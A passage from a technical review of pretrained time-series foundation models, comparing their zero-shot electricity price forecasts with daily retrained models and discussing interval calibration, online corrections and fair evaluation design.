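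### Pretrained time-series models

A pretrained time-series model, also called a time-series foundation model, learns general patterns from many real or simulated series. In zero-shot forecasting, it produces quantile forecasts for a new series directly from that series' recent past. Its parameters stay frozen, but its forecasts can still respond to a shift because the inputs are always current. Some of these models also accept a table of past inputs and outcomes, and infer the relation between them anew for each forecast. Filling the table from a moving window of examples works much like refitting a model on that window.

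*Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compares nine zero-shot models with two standard forecasters on day-ahead electricity prices from 2021 to 2025. The first standard forecaster is a linear model, re-estimated daily, with a conformal correction based on the most recent year of errors. The second is a set of four neural networks, retrained daily on the last 1,449 days, that predict the parameters of a flexible distribution. The paper scores the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels.

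| Forecaster | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, zero-shot | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| TimesFM-2.5, zero-shot | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai-2, zero-shot | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |
| Neural networks, retrained daily | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Linear model with conformal correction, re-estimated daily | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |

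TabPFN-3, which takes a table of past examples as input, beat the daily retrained networks by 12% to 15%. Two other versions of TabPFN also beat both standard forecasters in every market. Chronos-2 beat the networks only in Poland. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2 did worse than both standard forecasters in every market.

Some of these differences arise because the models can use different inputs. Day-ahead prices depend strongly on forecasts of load and renewable output, which Moirai-2 cannot take as inputs and TimesFM-2.5 can use only through a separate linear regression. In a simulated battery trading strategy, the daily retrained networks earned the most at the more cautious settings, although their accuracy score was worse than TabPFN-3's.

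Pretraining creates a further risk, because the training data may already contain the test prices. TabPFN was trained only on simulated data, which rules this out. Lipiecki and Weron also tested a version of Chronos-2 trained only on simulated data. It scored slightly better than the ordinary version in Germany and Poland and slightly worse in Spain, so this comparison shows no clear benefit from training on real data that might include the test period.

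Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result for Moirai in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*. They tested an earlier version of it and another pretrained model, ChronosX, on German prices in 2024. With only prices and calendar information as inputs, the two models gave the best forecasts after fine-tuning (further training) on German data. A neural forecaster with a quantile regression on top came close with about a thousandth of the parameters. It was also the only model that benefited from additional inputs such as load, which made Moirai much worse. The competing models were trained on prices up to the end of 2022, whereas Lipiecki and Weron retrained theirs every day. Lettner and colleagues ran each model only once, on one market, and call their rankings indicative.

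### Online corrections for pretrained models

Zero-shot intervals often have the wrong coverage. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for 14 models on 55 data sets. The 80% intervals of one model, Sundial, contained only 40% of outcomes.

The paper also tests a one-time recalibration, which relabels the forecasts using the earliest 20% of the data. For example, if only 90% of those outcomes fell below the 95% forecast but 95% fell below the 98% forecast, the method would use the 98% forecast as its 95% forecast from then on. On a Seattle traffic dataset, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

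Across all models, the recalibration reduced the calibration error (the gap between stated and actual frequencies) by 37% when all lead times were pooled, but by only 19% when each lead time was measured separately. When the calibration data came from random times instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%. A live forecaster could not sample this way, because some of the data would come from the future. But the larger reduction suggests that the right correction changes over time, in which case updating the correction as new data arrive could achieve part of the extra improvement.

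When Moirai-Small forecast pollution peaks on one data set, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile forecast, but errors at other pollution levels offset this on average. Relabelling the quantile levels in the same way for all forecasts does not correct this pattern, and neither would a single moving threshold.

Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, combine pretrained models with conformal prediction. The pretrained models need no training data from the new series, so most of the data can go into calibration. When data were scarce, the resulting intervals were more reliable than those from statistical models and boosted trees, and the advantage grew as the amount of data fell.

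Direct tests of online interval corrections on pretrained models are harder to find. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists several conformal methods for changing data, including a version of ACI that corrects bias. It notes that these methods had been tested only with other forecasters, such as boosted trees and small recurrent networks.

For point forecasts, there is already evidence that pretrained models benefit from online updating. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, leave the pretrained model frozen and combine its forecast with that of a small linear model:

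1. The linear model maps the recent past to the next values. New data update it at regular intervals without a full refit.
2. One set of weights compares the two forecasters' losses over the whole history, and another compares them only over the latest updates.
3. A third set of weights combines these two, depending on which has recently worked better.

The combination improved on the pretrained model alone in every experiment. A simple average of the two forecasts performed poorly, so the adaptive weights were necessary. Weights based on the pinball loss could extend the method to quantiles, but the experiments covered only squared-error point forecasts.

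*Position* (2026) argues that pretrained models are most useful when a new series has little history, but that a small model trained on the series itself can do better when data keep arriving. Lipiecki and Weron's results support the second claim for some pretrained models but not for TabPFN, which beat daily retrained models when both had four years of data.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

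The strongest periodic refit is usually feasible. In El Mahtout and Ziel's test, the standard deep network took about 4.5 hours for 730 refits, or 22 seconds per day. That is easily fast enough for forecasting daily prices, or hourly load as in Zhang and colleagues' London test. Comparisons should therefore include refits, with several window lengths and the same inputs as the online method. Computation matters more with five-minute data, thousands of series or large pretrained networks. It also matters in tuning, where trying 500 settings over a two-year validation period would take roughly 39 hours at 278 seconds each, and about 5.5 hours at 39 seconds each.

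Every method should use the same tuning data, which must end before the test begins. In the US results, the best fixed step size for 2021 looked mediocre in 2020, so choosing it with hindsight would have made online updating look better than it could have been in practice. Aggregation avoids choosing a single step size, and a fair test would give the refitted model an equivalent option, such as an average over several window lengths.

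For a fair comparison, all methods, including the simplest, must have the same data delay. De Vilmarest and colleagues' naive forecast for Britain repeats the load from two days earlier, while their naive forecast for the US cities repeats the previous day's load. Updating with values that a live forecaster would not yet have can unfairly favour the online method.

The test should include periods with and without a shift, to show both what a method can correct and whether it does harm otherwise. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) does this with simulated streams of 2,000 steps in which any change occurs at step 1,000. The method estimates the forecaster's recent bias and shifts the interval if the bias is large enough. Its interval score was 13% lower than that of ordinary ACI when the mean changed, and 17% lower when the mean and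 the noise changed together. The scores were almost identical when the stream was stable or only the noise changed.

Such tests are harder on real data because nobody knows exactly when the process changed. Sun and colleagues propose building streams with known shifts from real data. They sort a data set by an input strongly related to the outcome, split it into sections and train a generative network on each. Joining the generated sections produces an abrupt change, and shuffling observations around the boundary produces a gradual one. Real shifts also tend to affect many series at once. The 14 British regions all went through the same pandemic, so they provide much less independent evidence than 14 separate shifts would.

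The interval score should be reported alongside coverage, because methods with the same coverage can have very different interval scores. In the stream where the mean and noise changed together, ACI and its bias-corrected version both covered 89.8% of outcomes, but their interval scores were 10.06 and 8.38, respectively.

Averages over all quantile levels can also hide problems with the intervals. Suppose the outcomes are normal and a forecaster gets the mean right but predicts half the true standard deviation. Its continuous ranked probability score is only 8% worse than a perfect forecaster's, but its 90% intervals contain 59% of outcomes and their interval score is 52% worse. The British, US and zero-shot price results mostly use such averages, so a small difference in their tables may mean a much larger difference in the quality of the 90% intervals.
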